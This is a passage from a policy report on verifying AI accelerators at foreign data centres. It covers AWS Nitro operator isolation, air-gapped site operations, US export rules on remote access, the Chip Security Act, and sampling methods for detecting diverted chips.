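AWS goes further by designing its servers with no way for its own staff to log in. The Nitro Controller is the only gateway between a server and the control plane. To restart a server or replace its software, an administrator sends one of a limited set of commands, and the system verifies the sender's identity and permissions and logs the request. AWS says that none of these commands gives access to customer data and that even its most privileged staff cannot bypass the restriction.

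The hypervisor has no command line and no network connection of its own. It waits for instructions and never initiates communication. AWS's *Passive communications design* describes the same rule for the Controller, which responds to the control plane's regular requests for performance figures and logs. AWS can therefore treat any communication the Controller initiates as a sign of a fault or an intruder.

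AWS also restricts what its staff can do through those commands. AWS says that it can trace every administrative action to a named person, with no shared accounts, and that sensitive operations need several people's approval. One team controls access and another monitors it, so an employee who misused a permission would have to deceive colleagues on another team.

This design makes repairs harder. When a subtle fault appears, AWS engineers cannot examine the running machine, so they have to work with the customer to reproduce the problem on special test hardware, which AWS admits is less convenient. A small cloud company without spare test machines might struggle to afford the same policy.

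AWS hired the cybersecurity firm NCC Group to review the Nitro design, and AWS reports that the reviewers found no gaps, "as a matter of design", that would undermine its claims. The review is useful, but it covered only the architecture, and because it dates from 2023 it cannot cover later changes. The newest evidence comes from *Overview of the AWS Nitro System* (Wilson, 2026), which presents 330,000 lines of machine-checked proof for the Nitro Isolation Engine, the component that keeps virtual machines apart. The proof is much stronger evidence than a review, but it concerns leaks between tenants and does not prove that AWS staff have no access.

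The customer still has to trust AWS, which designs the Nitro hardware, writes its firmware, and can install signed updates while the machines are running. Nitro therefore protects a customer better against a curious or bribed employee than against a decision by AWS to change the design. AWS's service terms include its promise, so the customer has a legal claim if AWS breaks it.

Customers can apply the idea to their own staff too. AWS's *Isolate data from your own operators* explains how to build a machine image that even the customer's administrators cannot enter, and that the customer can check by attestation. A bank might use one for payment records, so that a dishonest administrator could start the service but not read them.

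### What the operator can no longer see

A design that protects the tenant from the operator also makes it harder for the operator to notice misuse. If the tenant at the hypothetical site said it was running a chatbot but was training a large model, the provider would see that the tenant had reserved 10,000 accelerators and kept them busy for months. It could not look in their memory to tell which the tenant was doing, and a government that ordered it to look would learn nothing more.

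The provider still has indirect clues about a workload. *Governing Through the Cloud* (2024), which examines how cloud companies could help regulate AI, finds that individual measurements of a workload reveal little but that several together can reveal more. A verifier might also measure a chip's activity from outside it. However, these methods produce estimates, which a tenant could dispute.

Confidential computing might eventually offer a better way to check how a tenant uses the hardware. The tenant could run an agreed checking program inside the protected area, next to its own work. The program would establish one fact, such as whether a training run stayed below a legal limit, and the hardware would sign the result. The verifier would learn the result without seeing the tenant's code, data or model.

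*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) classes workload attestation as needing further research and development before regulators could use it on AI accelerators. Baker and colleagues identify one of the missing steps. A verifier that knows the system software is genuine still needs a way to establish what the tenant's own code is doing, because the tenant may have disguised it.

Until that works, the contract should state which usage figures the provider will collect, how long it will keep them, and when it may show them to a verifier. Otherwise a tenant that has paid for a promise of privacy could reasonably object to the first request for those figures.

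### Connected and air-gapped sites

Everything so far assumes that the provider can reach the machines remotely. At a connected site, AWS can replace the Nitro firmware and hypervisor with almost no interruption to customers' work. At an air-gapped site, someone has to carry the software in. Google Cloud's *About Google Distributed Cloud air-gapped* describes how staff download the release on a computer with internet access, copy it to a portable drive, take it inside and calculate a checksum, another kind of fingerprint, to confirm that nothing changed on the way.

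The extra step delays updates, which is a security risk. If a site takes deliveries every three months and Google fixes a serious flaw the day after one, the machines keep the flaw for three months unless someone makes a special trip. Attestation is also affected, because NVIDIA provides its expected values and certificate checks through online services. Someone would need to bring copies to a disconnected verifier, which would not receive notice of a revoked certificate until the next delivery.

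The site also needs its own people to find and fix faults. Google Cloud's *Documentation audiences for Google Distributed Cloud air-gapped* assigns troubleshooting, patching, security monitoring and incident response to an "infrastructure operator group". An organisation that chooses an air-gapped system must therefore employ or hire that group, whereas a connected customer gets most of this work as part of the service.

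At either kind of site, someone in the building has to replace broken parts, which gives the host a plausible reason to move hardware out. For example, if one server in a hundred left the invented site for repair each month, 125 would leave in ten months. To tell repairs from diversion, the provider should record each server's accelerator identities before it leaves and have the repair workshop run an attestation check when it arrives. Any server that doesn't reach the workshop within a few days then needs an explanation.

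AWS and Google differ most in telemetry, the flow of status data from the machines. AWS's control plane collects it continuously from a connected site, but AWS warns that while an Outposts rack is disconnected, its network logs are not visible in the company's monitoring services. Google built its air-gapped racks to stay disconnected "in perpetuity", according to Google Cloud's *Google Distributed Cloud air-gapped racks*. Their logs, performance figures and audit records stay inside, and the customer decides how long to keep them and can copy them to its own security system.

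At an air-gapped site, the people under audit hold the evidence. If the site keeps its logs for 90 days, an inspector who comes once a year will find no logs from the first nine months. The contract should therefore set a retention period longer than the interval between audits, and require a second copy of the logs in a store that the operators cannot alter, perhaps in the auditor's own locked cabinet in the building.

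At a connected site, an auditor can compare the provider's control-plane logs with the customer's own account records. An entry deleted from one would remain in the other. An air gap removes this cross-check and the provider's power to shut the system down remotely.

### Who may work on the machines

AWS lets AI Factory customers set nationality and clearance conditions for staff. It offers similar conditions, including residency, for Dedicated Local Zones, which are AWS installations reserved for one customer or community.

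Both offers refer to local personnel, but a customer could easily read them as covering remote administrators too. The technician who replaces a power supply at the invented site may be a vetted citizen of country B, while the administrator who restarts the servers works in country A. If country B wants both workers to meet its conditions, the contract must cover remote administrators separately and require the provider to disclose where they work.

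Nationality conditions mainly affect whom a government can take legal action against. Country B can more easily prosecute a resident citizen who copies data or removes a server than someone who has flown home to country A. However, the technician's employer may still be in country A, and the technician would be in a difficult position if its instructions conflicted with local law. A security clearance, for which a government vets the person, addresses the separate risk of bribery or blackmail, and it can go out of date as the person's circumstances change.

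These conditions also make staff harder to find and more expensive. Keeping one person on duty around the clock takes 168 hours a week, or just over four people working 40 hours each. If nobody may enter the server hall alone, the site needs at least nine cleared technicians, before allowing for holidays and illness. In a small country, few people may have both the clearance and the skills.

Small teams also struggle to separate duties. Google's documentation for air-gapped systems distinguishes the people who maintain the infrastructure from the platform administrators who manage user accounts, but says organisations may combine some tasks. At a site with nine technicians, one person could end up creating accounts, installing updates and looking after the logs that record both. The customer should at least put somebody who does neither of the other jobs in charge of the logs.

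### Locks, seals and the removable key

Hardware protections are weaker against someone who has physical possession of the machines, and Gu and colleagues note that Nvidia's design is not meant to resist sophisticated physical attacks. Providers therefore also put barriers around the machines. An Outposts rack is a closed cabinet with a lockable door and built-in tamper detection, and AWS forbids anyone to modify or take apart the equipment. AWS publishes these details for Outposts, so an AI Factory customer should ask whether its racks have the same features.

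Each Outposts rack also has a removable device called the Nitro Security Key, and the rack cannot decrypt its stored data without it. AWS says that destroying the device makes the data permanently unreadable, so the customer can wipe a rack quickly in an emergency or before returning it. A careless or hostile visitor could also destroy the device, so AWS advises customers to control access to the racks and keep the entrances under video surveillance.

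A tamper-evident seal breaks or changes visibly when someone opens a cabinet but, unlike a lock, does little to stop them. It is useful only if someone else checks it. At the invented site, the provider should keep the list of seal numbers for the 313 racks and send its own inspector to check the seals against it, because the host controls both the cabinets and the cameras.

An electronic alarm can do this job faster at a connected site, where it could alert the provider within seconds of a door opening. At an air-gapped site, the alarm reaches only the people in the building, so if one of them opened the door, the provider would depend on a colleague to report it.

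## Legal conditions on the site, the owner and the user

Governments set conditions on data centres that apply even if no contract mentions them. The most detailed come from the United States, where Nvidia, Google and Amazon have their headquarters. The US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) decides which advanced chips need an export licence. Its *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) extended these controls, from 19 November 2026, to computing power that foreign data centres rent out. Following an executive order, the rule uses the term "super intelligence" where earlier rules used "artificial intelligence", but it concerns the same chips.

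### What makes a licence necessary

Under US rules, shipping an accelerator abroad is an export even if nothing is sold, so a provider that sends its own machines to a host in another country is an exporter even if it keeps title to them. The rules also cover many chips that have never been in the United States. BIS claims authority over the accelerators that TSMC makes in Taiwan because their production relies on American technology. BIS kept the worldwide reach of that claim in November, according to A&O Shearman's *BIS Interim Final Rule* (2026).

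The exporter may need a licence because of the destination, the recipient's parent company or the people who will use the computing. Destination is the easiest to check. Shipments of the most advanced accelerators to about 45 countries need a licence whoever the user is, according to Legal 500's *‘AI Diffusion’ 2.0* (2026). Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where BIS sees a high risk of diversion, joined the list in November. An exporter can still ship to these five without a licence if the recipient or its ultimate parent is headquartered in the United States, but must then send BIS monthly reports.

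A recipient can need a licence in any country because of where its parent company is based. US rules restrict companies whose own headquarters, or those of their ultimate parent, are in Macau or one of 22 countries under a US arms embargo, including China, Russia, Iran and North Korea. A Chinese company's subsidiary in Norway would therefore need a licence for its accelerators, and BIS would start from a presumption of refusal.

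### What the seller must find out

An exporter often asks the buyer for an end-use statement, a signed declaration of who will receive the goods, where they will go and what the buyer will do with them. BIS can penalise a buyer who lies in the statement. But the statement does not prove what happens after delivery, and an exporter cannot rely on it when other facts contradict it.

Several US restrictions apply only to a party with "knowledge" of a forbidden use. The legal meaning of the word is wider than the everyday one and includes awareness that something is highly probable (Jones Day, *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power*, 2026). If a buyer has told its investors that a Shanghai company will rent most of its new data centre, the seller cannot claim ignorance on the grounds that it never read the rental contract.

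Under the November rule, a company supplying chips to a foreign data centre must find out how the data centre checks its own customers, and whether anyone in a restricted country directly or indirectly owns or controls any of those customers. Lawyers differ slightly on what happens if the data centre cannot or will not answer. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) reads the rule as presuming that the supplier knows of a forbidden use, while National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) describes a red flag that the supplier must resolve before proceeding. On either reading, the supplier cannot safely ship until it has an answer.

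Careful checks limit a seller's liability because liability depends on what the seller knew at the time of the transaction, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). A seller that asked the right questions, kept the answers and had no reason to doubt them would have a good defence if a tenant later turned out to be a front for a restricted company. The same care would not excuse a seller that ignored the destination list. Unless the exemption for American companies applies, a shipment to Thailand needs a licence even if the hardware's users are innocent.

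These questions can be commercially awkward. Google is supplying TPUs to Oracle, which competes with Google's cloud business and will not want to hand over its customer list. A buyer like Oracle could offer the country of each customer's ultimate owner without naming the customer, or ask an independent auditor to confirm the checks. Suppliers would need to ask BIS whether it accepts either substitute.

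### Duties that follow the machines

US export controls still apply after the machines are sold. Moving them from one foreign country to another is a "reexport", and passing them to a new user within the same country is an "in-country transfer". Either can require a licence, no matter who does it. If the host at the invented site sold 60 servers to a company across the border, it would need to check the buyer much as the original exporter checked the host.

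Chips built into another product remain subject to these controls. US rules normally disregard a small share of American components in a foreign-made machine, but a company cannot use that allowance if it knows, at any point in the supply chain, that the chips will be put to the restricted data-centre use.

The November rule can also apply when hardware does not move. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) reports that BIS treats a change "from a non-prohibited end-use to a prohibited end-use" as an in-country transfer. Whoever possesses the hardware or is responsible for it must then get a licence, including an operator that had no part in importing it. For example, a financing vehicle that repossessed leased accelerators would have to check the next tenant, even if the chips stayed in their racks.

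A supplier whose shipment needs no licence must tell the recipient that a change of use may require one, so that later holders know this. A host should expect this notice with its delivery and pass the same terms on to its operator and tenants.

### Computing rented from another country

For years BIS held that renting out computing power was not an export. Legal 500's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule On Remote Access To Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026) traces this position to a 2009 advisory opinion, which BIS reaffirmed in 2014. BIS reasoned that a cloud company was "not shipping or transmitting any commodity, software, or technology to the user".

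That reasoning left a large gap once the United States began restricting chip sales to China, because Chinese companies that could not buy the most advanced accelerators could apparently rent them elsewhere. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) reports that Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand became regular top-ten importers of AI chips while Chinese demand for direct purchases collapsed. An inspector could count the chips in a Malaysian data centre and find them all where their export papers declared, while engineers in China trained models on them.

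BIS now requires a licence to supply advanced chips to any foreign data centre that the supplier knows will give restricted companies access to more than 12 million units of total processing performance (TPP). A chip's TPP is its speed, in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. An H100 performs about 2,000 trillion 8-bit operations per second, so its TPP is about 16,000 and the threshold is about 750 H100s. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) gives the same figure.

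If the invented site's accelerators match Ironwood TPUs, about 330 of them, filling 41 of the site's 1,250 servers, reach the threshold. A host could therefore reach it by renting about 3% of its machines to a restricted company. Such a tenant using the whole site would use about 31 times the threshold amount.

Dividing capacity among tenants or sites may not keep it under the limit, because BIS adds together the access that restricted companies have at one data centre or at several "linked" ones that share work and resources. Four unrelated Chinese tenants with 100 of these accelerators each would appear to exceed the limit together. Indirect access also counts, so a licence must be in place if a tenant from an unrestricted country uses capacity above the limit to train models for a Chinese client.

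TPP measures speed, regardless of how long the accelerators are used. Read literally, the rule would let a restricted company use 300 of the site's accelerators all year without anyone needing a licence, while giving it 400 for a weekend would require one. The year's use would provide more than a hundred times as much computing as the weekend's.

Renting remains easier to get approved than buying. BIS will consider data-centre applications case by case, whereas it presumes refusal for most direct sales of advanced chips to restricted companies. BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), issued in January, also makes certain licences for direct sales to China conditional on customer checks to prevent unauthorised remote access.

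No licence is needed if a data centre provides the computing only for "commercial recommender systems", which rank or suggest products and content to users, and the supplier reports the arrangement to BIS. The exemption does not cover any system that generates text, images, audio, video or software. The operator therefore needs to know what the tenant is running, but Nitro-style servers and confidential virtual machines are designed to hide this. A tenant's promise may be enough at first, but the operator should not use the exemption unless the contract lets it ask for evidence.

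Data centres that already served restricted companies above the threshold have until 17 February 2027, 90 days after 19 November 2026, to obtain a licence if they want to continue. Otherwise they face "future export restrictions". BIS has not explained what happens to a data centre that applies in time but is still waiting for a decision when the deadline passes.

#### Disputes about the past and about BIS's powers

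BIS also maintains that some remote access was already illegal. A 2023 rule required a licence for exports "for an entity" with a restricted parent. BIS now says this wording always covered a data centre where such a company bought the chips, directly or indirectly, or remotely used more than half the computing. BIS says companies that broke that requirement should report themselves. Morrison Foerster calls BIS's claims about past deployments contestable, and *BIS Buys a New Toaster* treats them as a retroactive ban.

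An operator with older contracts cannot safely ignore the claim, but it has some protection. According to Greenberg Traurig's *Enforcement Pause Has Limits*, guidance from May 2026 allowed genuine data-centre operators that otherwise followed the rules to keep using already installed chips until further notice. That permission covers the operator's use of the chips, but does not settle whether the original exporter should have had a licence.

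Nvidia's own policy uses the same one-half figure. The company has indicated that it will not sell to customers who rent more than 50% of their GPUs to Chinese companies, according to ABP Live's *Nvidia Warns Customers Of Legal Trouble Over China's Access To AI Chips*. At the invented site, half is 625 servers but the new legal threshold is 41, so a host could easily satisfy Nvidia's policy and still break the law.

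It is also uncertain whether BIS has the power to regulate remote access in this way. BIS can argue that it is still controlling goods, since it requires a licence for supplying the chips or changing their use. But a company that opens an account for a new customer moves no goods, and BIS had long treated remote access as outside its rules. WilmerHale adds that BIS supported a bill to extend its authority to remote access, apparently believing it needed one.

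That bill, the Remote Access Security Act, passed the House of Representatives in January 2026 but has not passed the Senate. It would give the Commerce Department's authority over remote access a firmer legal basis. If the Senate does not act before this Congress ends in early January 2027, the sponsors will have to reintroduce the bill. Until Congress or a court settles the question, a host that wants to keep buying American chips has good reason to comply, because BIS can restrict its supply long before any lawsuit ends.

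The November rule does not appear to cover accelerators that stay in the United States, because they are not exported. A restricted company that rents them in an American data centre would therefore fall outside the rule. The Cloud Security Act, a bill that Josh Gottheimer and John Moolenaar introduced in June, could cover some of these cases. It would let cloud companies report suspected misuse to the Commerce Department, according to IANS's *US Lawmakers Target China AI Loophole with Cloud Security Act* (2026). Reporting would be voluntary, so the bill would help most where a company already wanted to report misuse.

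### Approving a data centre in advance

Licensing each shipment separately is slow. In 2024, BIS's *Expansion of Validated End User Authorization* created the Data Center Validated End User authorisation, which let exporters supply a data centre that BIS had approved without applying for individual licences. Export Compliance Daily (2024) reported that the host country's government had to assure the United States that the technology would be "safe and secure".

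According to CustomsMobile's *Data Center VEU Authorization Guidelines*, applicants needed a good record, or at least a credible plan, on physical, cyber and personnel security, compliance with US export law and respect for human rights. An approved data centre had to keep inventory logs and report every six months. These records would have been valuable to an inspector, who could have compared the latest inventory with the machines in the racks.

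The authorisation is no longer in force. Its guidelines were still in the regulations in August 2026, but A&O Shearman and Holland & Knight both confirm that the November rule removed them. They were removed along with the AI Diffusion Rule, a January 2025 framework that would have required licences worldwide and that BIS never enforced. Any contract that names the authorisation as its legal basis needs a new legal basis.

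The closest surviving rule applies only to the United Arab Emirates. Most advanced accelerators sent there need a licence, which BIS presumes it will grant. Exporters don't need one if the recipient and all the end users are on a list of approved companies, but the licence requirement would return if a new tenant were not on the list. The data-centre rule on restricted companies still applies to everyone.

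A draft US framework that emerged in March 2026 would have set conditions by order size, with site visits for very large orders and possible monitoring conditions even for small ones. BIS did not adopt that scheme in its November rule, which sorts transactions mainly by destination and by who will use the computing. A seller can therefore comply with the November rule using documents alone. A host could truthfully report every tenant's ownership while some of its servers were no longer in the building, and the rule would not require anyone to visit the site.

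### The Chip Security Act

The Chip Security Act would deal with missing servers more directly. Members of Congress introduced the bill in May 2025, and the House Foreign Affairs Committee approved it unanimously in March 2026. According to the committee's text, quoted in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026), the Commerce Department would have to require a "chip security mechanism" within a year of the bill becoming law. The requirement would apply to covered chips that are exported, reexported or transferred within a foreign country. The mechanism would have to allow reliable checks on whether a chip has been illegally diverted to a country of concern.

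The mechanism could be site inspections, company statements or signals that help locate the chip, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). Companies would therefore not necessarily have to add anything to the chip. The news report calls the company statements "attestations", but they are different from cryptographic attestations, which a chip signs. The Commerce Department would choose which mechanisms to require, but only from techniques that were feasible when the bill became law. The duty to verify would apply only as far as practicable.

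Those qualifications leave many outcomes possible. At the invented site, the department might require only an annual count of the servers, or it might require each accelerator to answer signals from a computer at a known place. Rehman, who does not claim legal expertise, objects that the text refers to "periodic" audits without requiring them to be random or at short notice. A host that knew the date could bring diverted servers back for the count. The objection is sound, but the department could meet it by setting stricter terms in the detailed rules.

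In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Representative Bill Foster, a co-sponsor, has since said that Nvidia's staff told him privately that the company could implement them. Nvidia put nothing in writing and Foster's account is second-hand, but it weakens the argument that the technology does not exist.

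The bill also states that it does not require kill switches, which would let someone disable a chip remotely, or geofencing, which would stop a chip working outside an approved area. Both remain legal, so a manufacturer could still add either one, and a later law could require it. A host that wants a guarantee against remote shutdown therefore has to get it in its contract with the provider.

As worded, the requirement applies when somebody ships or transfers a chip, so it would probably not cover accelerators that a host installed before the deadline and never passed on. The bill also concerns diversion, so the mechanism would not cover a tenant's remote use of a chip that stayed in its approved location.

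The Chip Security Act was not yet law in early December 2026, but congressional leaders had agreed to attach it to the annual defence bill and the chairman of the Senate Banking Committee had given the last approval needed, according to Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*. Eastland's sources said the text had changed little. Congress has passed a defence bill every year for half a century, so the act will probably pass with it. The same package includes the AI Overwatch Act, which concerns chip sales to China, and the Match Act, which concerns chipmaking equipment.

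### The host country's law and the wish for independence

Data centres abroad are subject to other laws as well as US rules. Malaysia's trade minister said in November that data centres there would have to disclose their GPU imports and power use, The Vanguard USA reported. Malaysia and Singapore are investigating whether companies sent on servers or chips in breach of their declarations, according to The Korea Times' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI* (2026).

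In these cases the host country's aims overlap with Washington's, and the United States is also applying pressure to keep them aligned. BIS has warned that countries tolerating evasion could face import restrictions, new licence requirements for chips or a lower status in the US export system. A small country that depends on American accelerators may find it easier to enforce the US rules than to dispute them.

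The two sets of laws can nevertheless conflict. Suppose country B forbids companies to disclose their customers' ownership to foreigners. The host would break local law by answering the supplier's questions, but if it refused, the supplier could not safely ship. The parties could ask country B for permission, or appoint a local auditor to examine the records and report only whether any customer has a restricted owner. If neither is possible, the host would have to find hardware that US rules do not cover.

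A conflict can also arise after the machines are running. Country A might order the provider to stop serving a tenant that country B's law entitles to continued service, so the provider would break one country's law whatever it did. The contract cannot override either government, but it can determine who bears the cost. It should specify whether a legal order excuses the provider from performing, how much notice the tenant gets and whether the provider must refund unused rent.

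Customers can weaken a foreign government's practical hold by using an air-gapped system or buying the hardware outright. Neither changes their legal position under US rules, which apply to the chips themselves. A buyer in country B still needs a licence before renting enough of them to a restricted company, even if the buyer's data centre is air-gapped.

The buyer might decide that nobody would find out, or that it could survive the penalty. BIS has little direct power over a foreign company with no American business, but it can put the company on the Entity List, which restricts exports to it. The host would then have trouble getting replacement accelerators, and perhaps new firmware. A host with spare parts and no plans to expand could manage for years, but one that expected to replace its chips in 2030 would have much more to lose.

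### The invented site with two different owners

Suppose, for the hypothetical site, that country A is the United States and the tenant from country C has no restricted owner. Under these rules, whether the provider or the host owns the machines then affects both the licence and later duties.

| Situation | US provider owns the machines | Host in country B buys them |
|---|---|---|
| Country B is not among the 45 or so listed countries | No licence | No licence |
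| Country B is Malaysia | No licence, but monthly reports to BIS | Licence before shipment |
| Restricted companies later get access to more than about 330 accelerators | Provider needs a licence | Host needs a licence |

If the provider owns the hardware, the first shipment is simple in most places. Even in Malaysia, the provider can rely on the exemption for companies with American headquarters, although it should confirm that BIS regards it as the recipient while the servers are in someone else's building. The provider must also check the tenant's ownership. Because it runs the control plane, it can see how many accelerators each account has reserved and keep the number below the threshold. It would still need a licence to exceed the threshold, because the data-centre rule makes no exception for sites that American companies run.

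If the provider were in Japan, it could not use the American exemption. The accelerators would still fall under US rules because of how TSMC makes them, so the provider would need a licence to install them in Malaysia.

If the host owns the servers, more of the work moves to country B. A Malaysian host would need the licence before the servers left the exporter. It would have to show the seller how it checks its customers, and from then on it would be responsible for any change of use. If it later let a restricted company use 41 servers without permission, the seller would have a good defence as long as it had no earlier warning. The seller would also have a reason to refuse the host's next order.

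If the provider runs the site for three years and then sells the machines to the Malaysian host, the sale would probably count as an in-country transfer, even though no server moves. Such a transfer needs a licence, so the parties should make the purchase conditional on BIS granting one. Otherwise, the host might have to pay for machines it could not lawfully take over.

A change in the tenant's ownership could cause more trouble. If a Chinese company bought the tenant halfway through its contract, the same staff might keep running the same model on the same 10,000 accelerators, but the tenant would now have a restricted parent and far more capacity than the threshold allows. No log or inspection of the machines would reveal the purchase. The contract should oblige the tenant to announce any planned sale well before it closes, and allow the operator to reduce the tenant's access if no licence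 has arrived by the closing date.

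## Checking location through records and inspections

An inspector can see whether a server is still in its rack, but not whether the tenant has a new owner. Four of the methods that Avellar and Grunewald describe for checking a chip's location depend more on people than on new technology. A verifier can follow the paperwork, visit the site, direct someone who carries a camera through it, or tell the host to send particular chips back. All four methods compare serial numbers with a list, so an inaccurate list can undermine any of them.

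### Following the paperwork

The checker picks a random sample of exported chips and traces each one from the manufacturer to the building where it should now be. At the invented site, the checker would start with the purchase order, the invoice, the end-use statement and any export licence, and confirm that they name the same parties, quantities and destination. The checker would then go through the carrier's tracking data and the air waybill or bill of lading, which travels with the goods, and finally the host's receiving report and inventory log. If the waybill shows 320 servers landing in country B and the host logged 310, ten servers are unaccounted for.

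This method works well when one company has all the records, as the provider does here, but badly when chips pass through several sellers. Nvidia's accelerators can go through a server builder, a distributor and a reseller before reaching a customer, and there are many small resellers around the world. A checker would need access to each seller's records, and would sometimes need a foreign government's help to get it. Avellar and Grunewald therefore see the method mainly as a way to confirm that American companies and their subsidiaries are not selling directly to prohibited customers.

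BIS's licence applications and export filings also show only what exporters have shipped, not what is in a building today. Since BIS abolished its advance approvals, and the inventory logs that came with them, a verifier who wants a current list has to get one through a licence condition or a contract. The list should give each accelerator's serial number, server and rack, and record every repair.

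### Visiting the site

Before a visit, the company sends the inspectors its licence, end-use statement, inventory list, rack map and receiving logs, along with the names and credentials of the staff who will meet them. At the site, the inspectors choose machines at random, read the serial numbers and compare them with the inventory list and with the quantities reported to BIS. They photograph what they checked, with the time and place embedded in the image, and write a report that lists any discrepancies and the host's explanations.

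A matching label is weak evidence because anyone can print or move one. Avellar and Grunewald advise inspectors to test whether the equipment works and to look for signs of tampering on the labels. If a label is in doubt, the inspector can have the chip switched on and run an attestation check, which a replica would fail.

Even without a list, inspectors can compare export records with the space in a company's buildings. If the records suggest that a company holds 10,000 accelerators and its only building has room for 2,000, the rest must be somewhere else.

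Inspection visits are costly and intrusive. An inspector has to travel, the host has to admit outsiders to a secure hall, and a tenant with confidential work may object. Avellar and Grunewald would reserve visits for high-risk exports and for cases where another check has found something unusual.

### Directing a camera from a distance

In a video walkthrough, one of the host's staff carries a camera and the auditor tells them what to show. The auditor might ask to see the outside of the building, then the door to the server hall, then the third server in a particular rack with its cover open. The instructions have to be unpredictable because current AI tools can generate a convincing fake video feed. Asking the person to hold up a code the auditor has just made up helps show that the video is live.

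A code does not show which building the camera is in, so the auditor should have the walk start outside, at something recognisable, and continue without a break to the racks. The camera can also attach signed time and location data to the video, which a cheat would have to forge during the call.

Fixed cameras are an alternative for a site that needs constant monitoring. The International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear facilities, seals its cameras in cases that show tampering. For data centres, Avellar and Grunewald suggest giving each camera a cryptographic identity and placing it in view of another, so that the second camera records anybody who covers the first one's lens. Fixed cameras intrude mainly during installation, whereas a walkthrough takes up staff time at every check.

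### Asking for a chip back

The verifier can also require the host to send chips in for inspection. Under this proposal, BIS would keep a register of controlled chips and their owners, draw serial numbers at random, and order the owners to send those chips to a nearby US embassy, consulate or commercial office within 24 to 48 hours. Staff there would check the chips and send them back. A late or missing chip would lead to an investigation or a site visit.

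The method depends on the short deadline. A host that had sold its accelerators to a buyer in China would have two days at most to find the right one, remove it from a working server and smuggle it back. The owner would also have to use an established courier, which makes it harder to post the chip from somewhere it should not be. The test is weaker if the chips are in a warehouse just over the border, since a van could bring one back overnight.

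BIS does not yet run such a programme, which would need secure storage and trained staff at each post. Avellar and Grunewald suggest starting in a few places where the risk of diversion is high, such as Singapore, Thailand and Malaysia, with a stock of spare chips to lend to owners while theirs are away. The programme would be harder to run for hardware that does not come apart easily. For example, a request for one Ironwood TPU might take all four on its tray out of service.

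| Method | Access needed | Rated effectiveness |
|---|---|---|
| Tracing documents | Not invasive | Low |
| Site visit | Invasive | High |
| Directed video walkthrough | Relatively invasive | Medium |
| Random return request | Relatively invasive | High |

Avellar and Grunewald based the ratings on their own judgement and did not test the methods. "High" means that even a well-funded, state-backed group would find the method difficult to evade, "medium" that a sophisticated cheat could get round it, and "low" that a moderately resourced cheat could do so alone. The high rating for site visits assumes that inspectors check more than the stickers on the hardware.

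### How many chips to check

Reading 10,000 serial numbers would take days, but a verifier can learn a lot from a small random sample. Suppose that a fraction *f* of the accelerators on the list is missing. One randomly chosen check finds a missing chip with probability *f* and fails to find one with probability 1 − *f*. If the checks are independent, the chance that all *n* of them fail is (1 − *f*) multiplied by itself *n* times. The chance of finding at least one missing chip is therefore:

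1 − (1 − *f*)^*n*

To have a 95% chance of finding at least one missing chip, the verifier needs enough checks, *n*, to bring (1 − *f*)^*n* down to 0.05, where *f* is the fraction of chips missing. That takes 59 checks if 5% of the chips are missing and about 300 if 1% are. The number needed is roughly three divided by *f*.

| Missing from the invented site | Checks for a 95% chance | Checks for a 99% chance |
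|---|---|---|
| 1,000 accelerators (10%) | 29 | 44 |
| 500 accelerators (5%) | 59 | 90 |
| 100 accelerators (1%) | 299 | 459 |

The formula slightly overestimates the number of checks needed, because it allows for an inspector checking the same chip twice. Without repeats, the 1% case needs 294 checks instead of 299. The number of checks hardly depends on the size of the site, so 59 would also be enough for 100,000 accelerators, but the missing 5% would then be 5,000 chips.

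Chips usually leave in whole servers, so reading every chip in a server adds little to reading one. If 5% of the chips are missing and all of them left in whole servers, an inspector who reads all eight chips in each of eight servers has a 34% chance of catching the loss, because the 64 readings amount to only eight independent checks. Reading one chip in each of 64 servers raises the chance to 96%. Sampling more servers and reading one or two chips in each is therefore better.

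The verifier can use return requests to spread the sample over time. Five requests a month would give it a 23% chance of catching a 5% loss in the first month and a 95% chance by the end of the year. Avellar and Grunewald expect such requests to add little to the work that data centres already do, citing a study of 1,056 Nvidia GPUs in which 0.45% needed replacing each year. At the invented site, that rate means 45 replacements a year, so 60 return requests would more than double that number. The burden would be small only if the programme requested a few chips from each of many sites.

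If 1% of the chips are missing, 59 checks will find nothing 55% of the time, so a clean result doesn't prove that every chip is present. A single mismatch may also be innocent. If clerks have mistyped 1% of the serial numbers, 59 checks have a 45% chance of hitting at least one of the errors, so inspectors should ask about a mismatch before accusing anyone.

### What breaks the calculation

The formula assumes that the list is complete. If the host draws up the inventory and leaves out servers it has sold, every chip on the list will be in place and no sample will reveal the missing ones. The verifier should therefore draw the sample from the exporter's shipping records and use the host's inventory only to find the machines. Nuclear inspectors faced a similar problem in the late 1980s and early 1990s, when they concentrated on declared facilities and failed to detect Iraq's secret weapons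 programme.

The formula also assumes that a check always recognises a missing chip. If copied labels fool the inspector half the time, detecting a 5% loss takes 119 checks instead of 59. If they fool the inspector every time, even a full count will not reveal the loss.

Most importantly, the host must have no influence over the sample. A host that chooses which racks to open can choose full ones, and a host that receives the serial numbers a week early has time to bring machines back. The inspector should generate the sample and reveal each serial number only once in the data hall. If the host refuses a check, the inspector should count that chip as missing, because a host that has moved chips will refuse the checks that would reveal it.

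### Dummy servers in the Super Micro case

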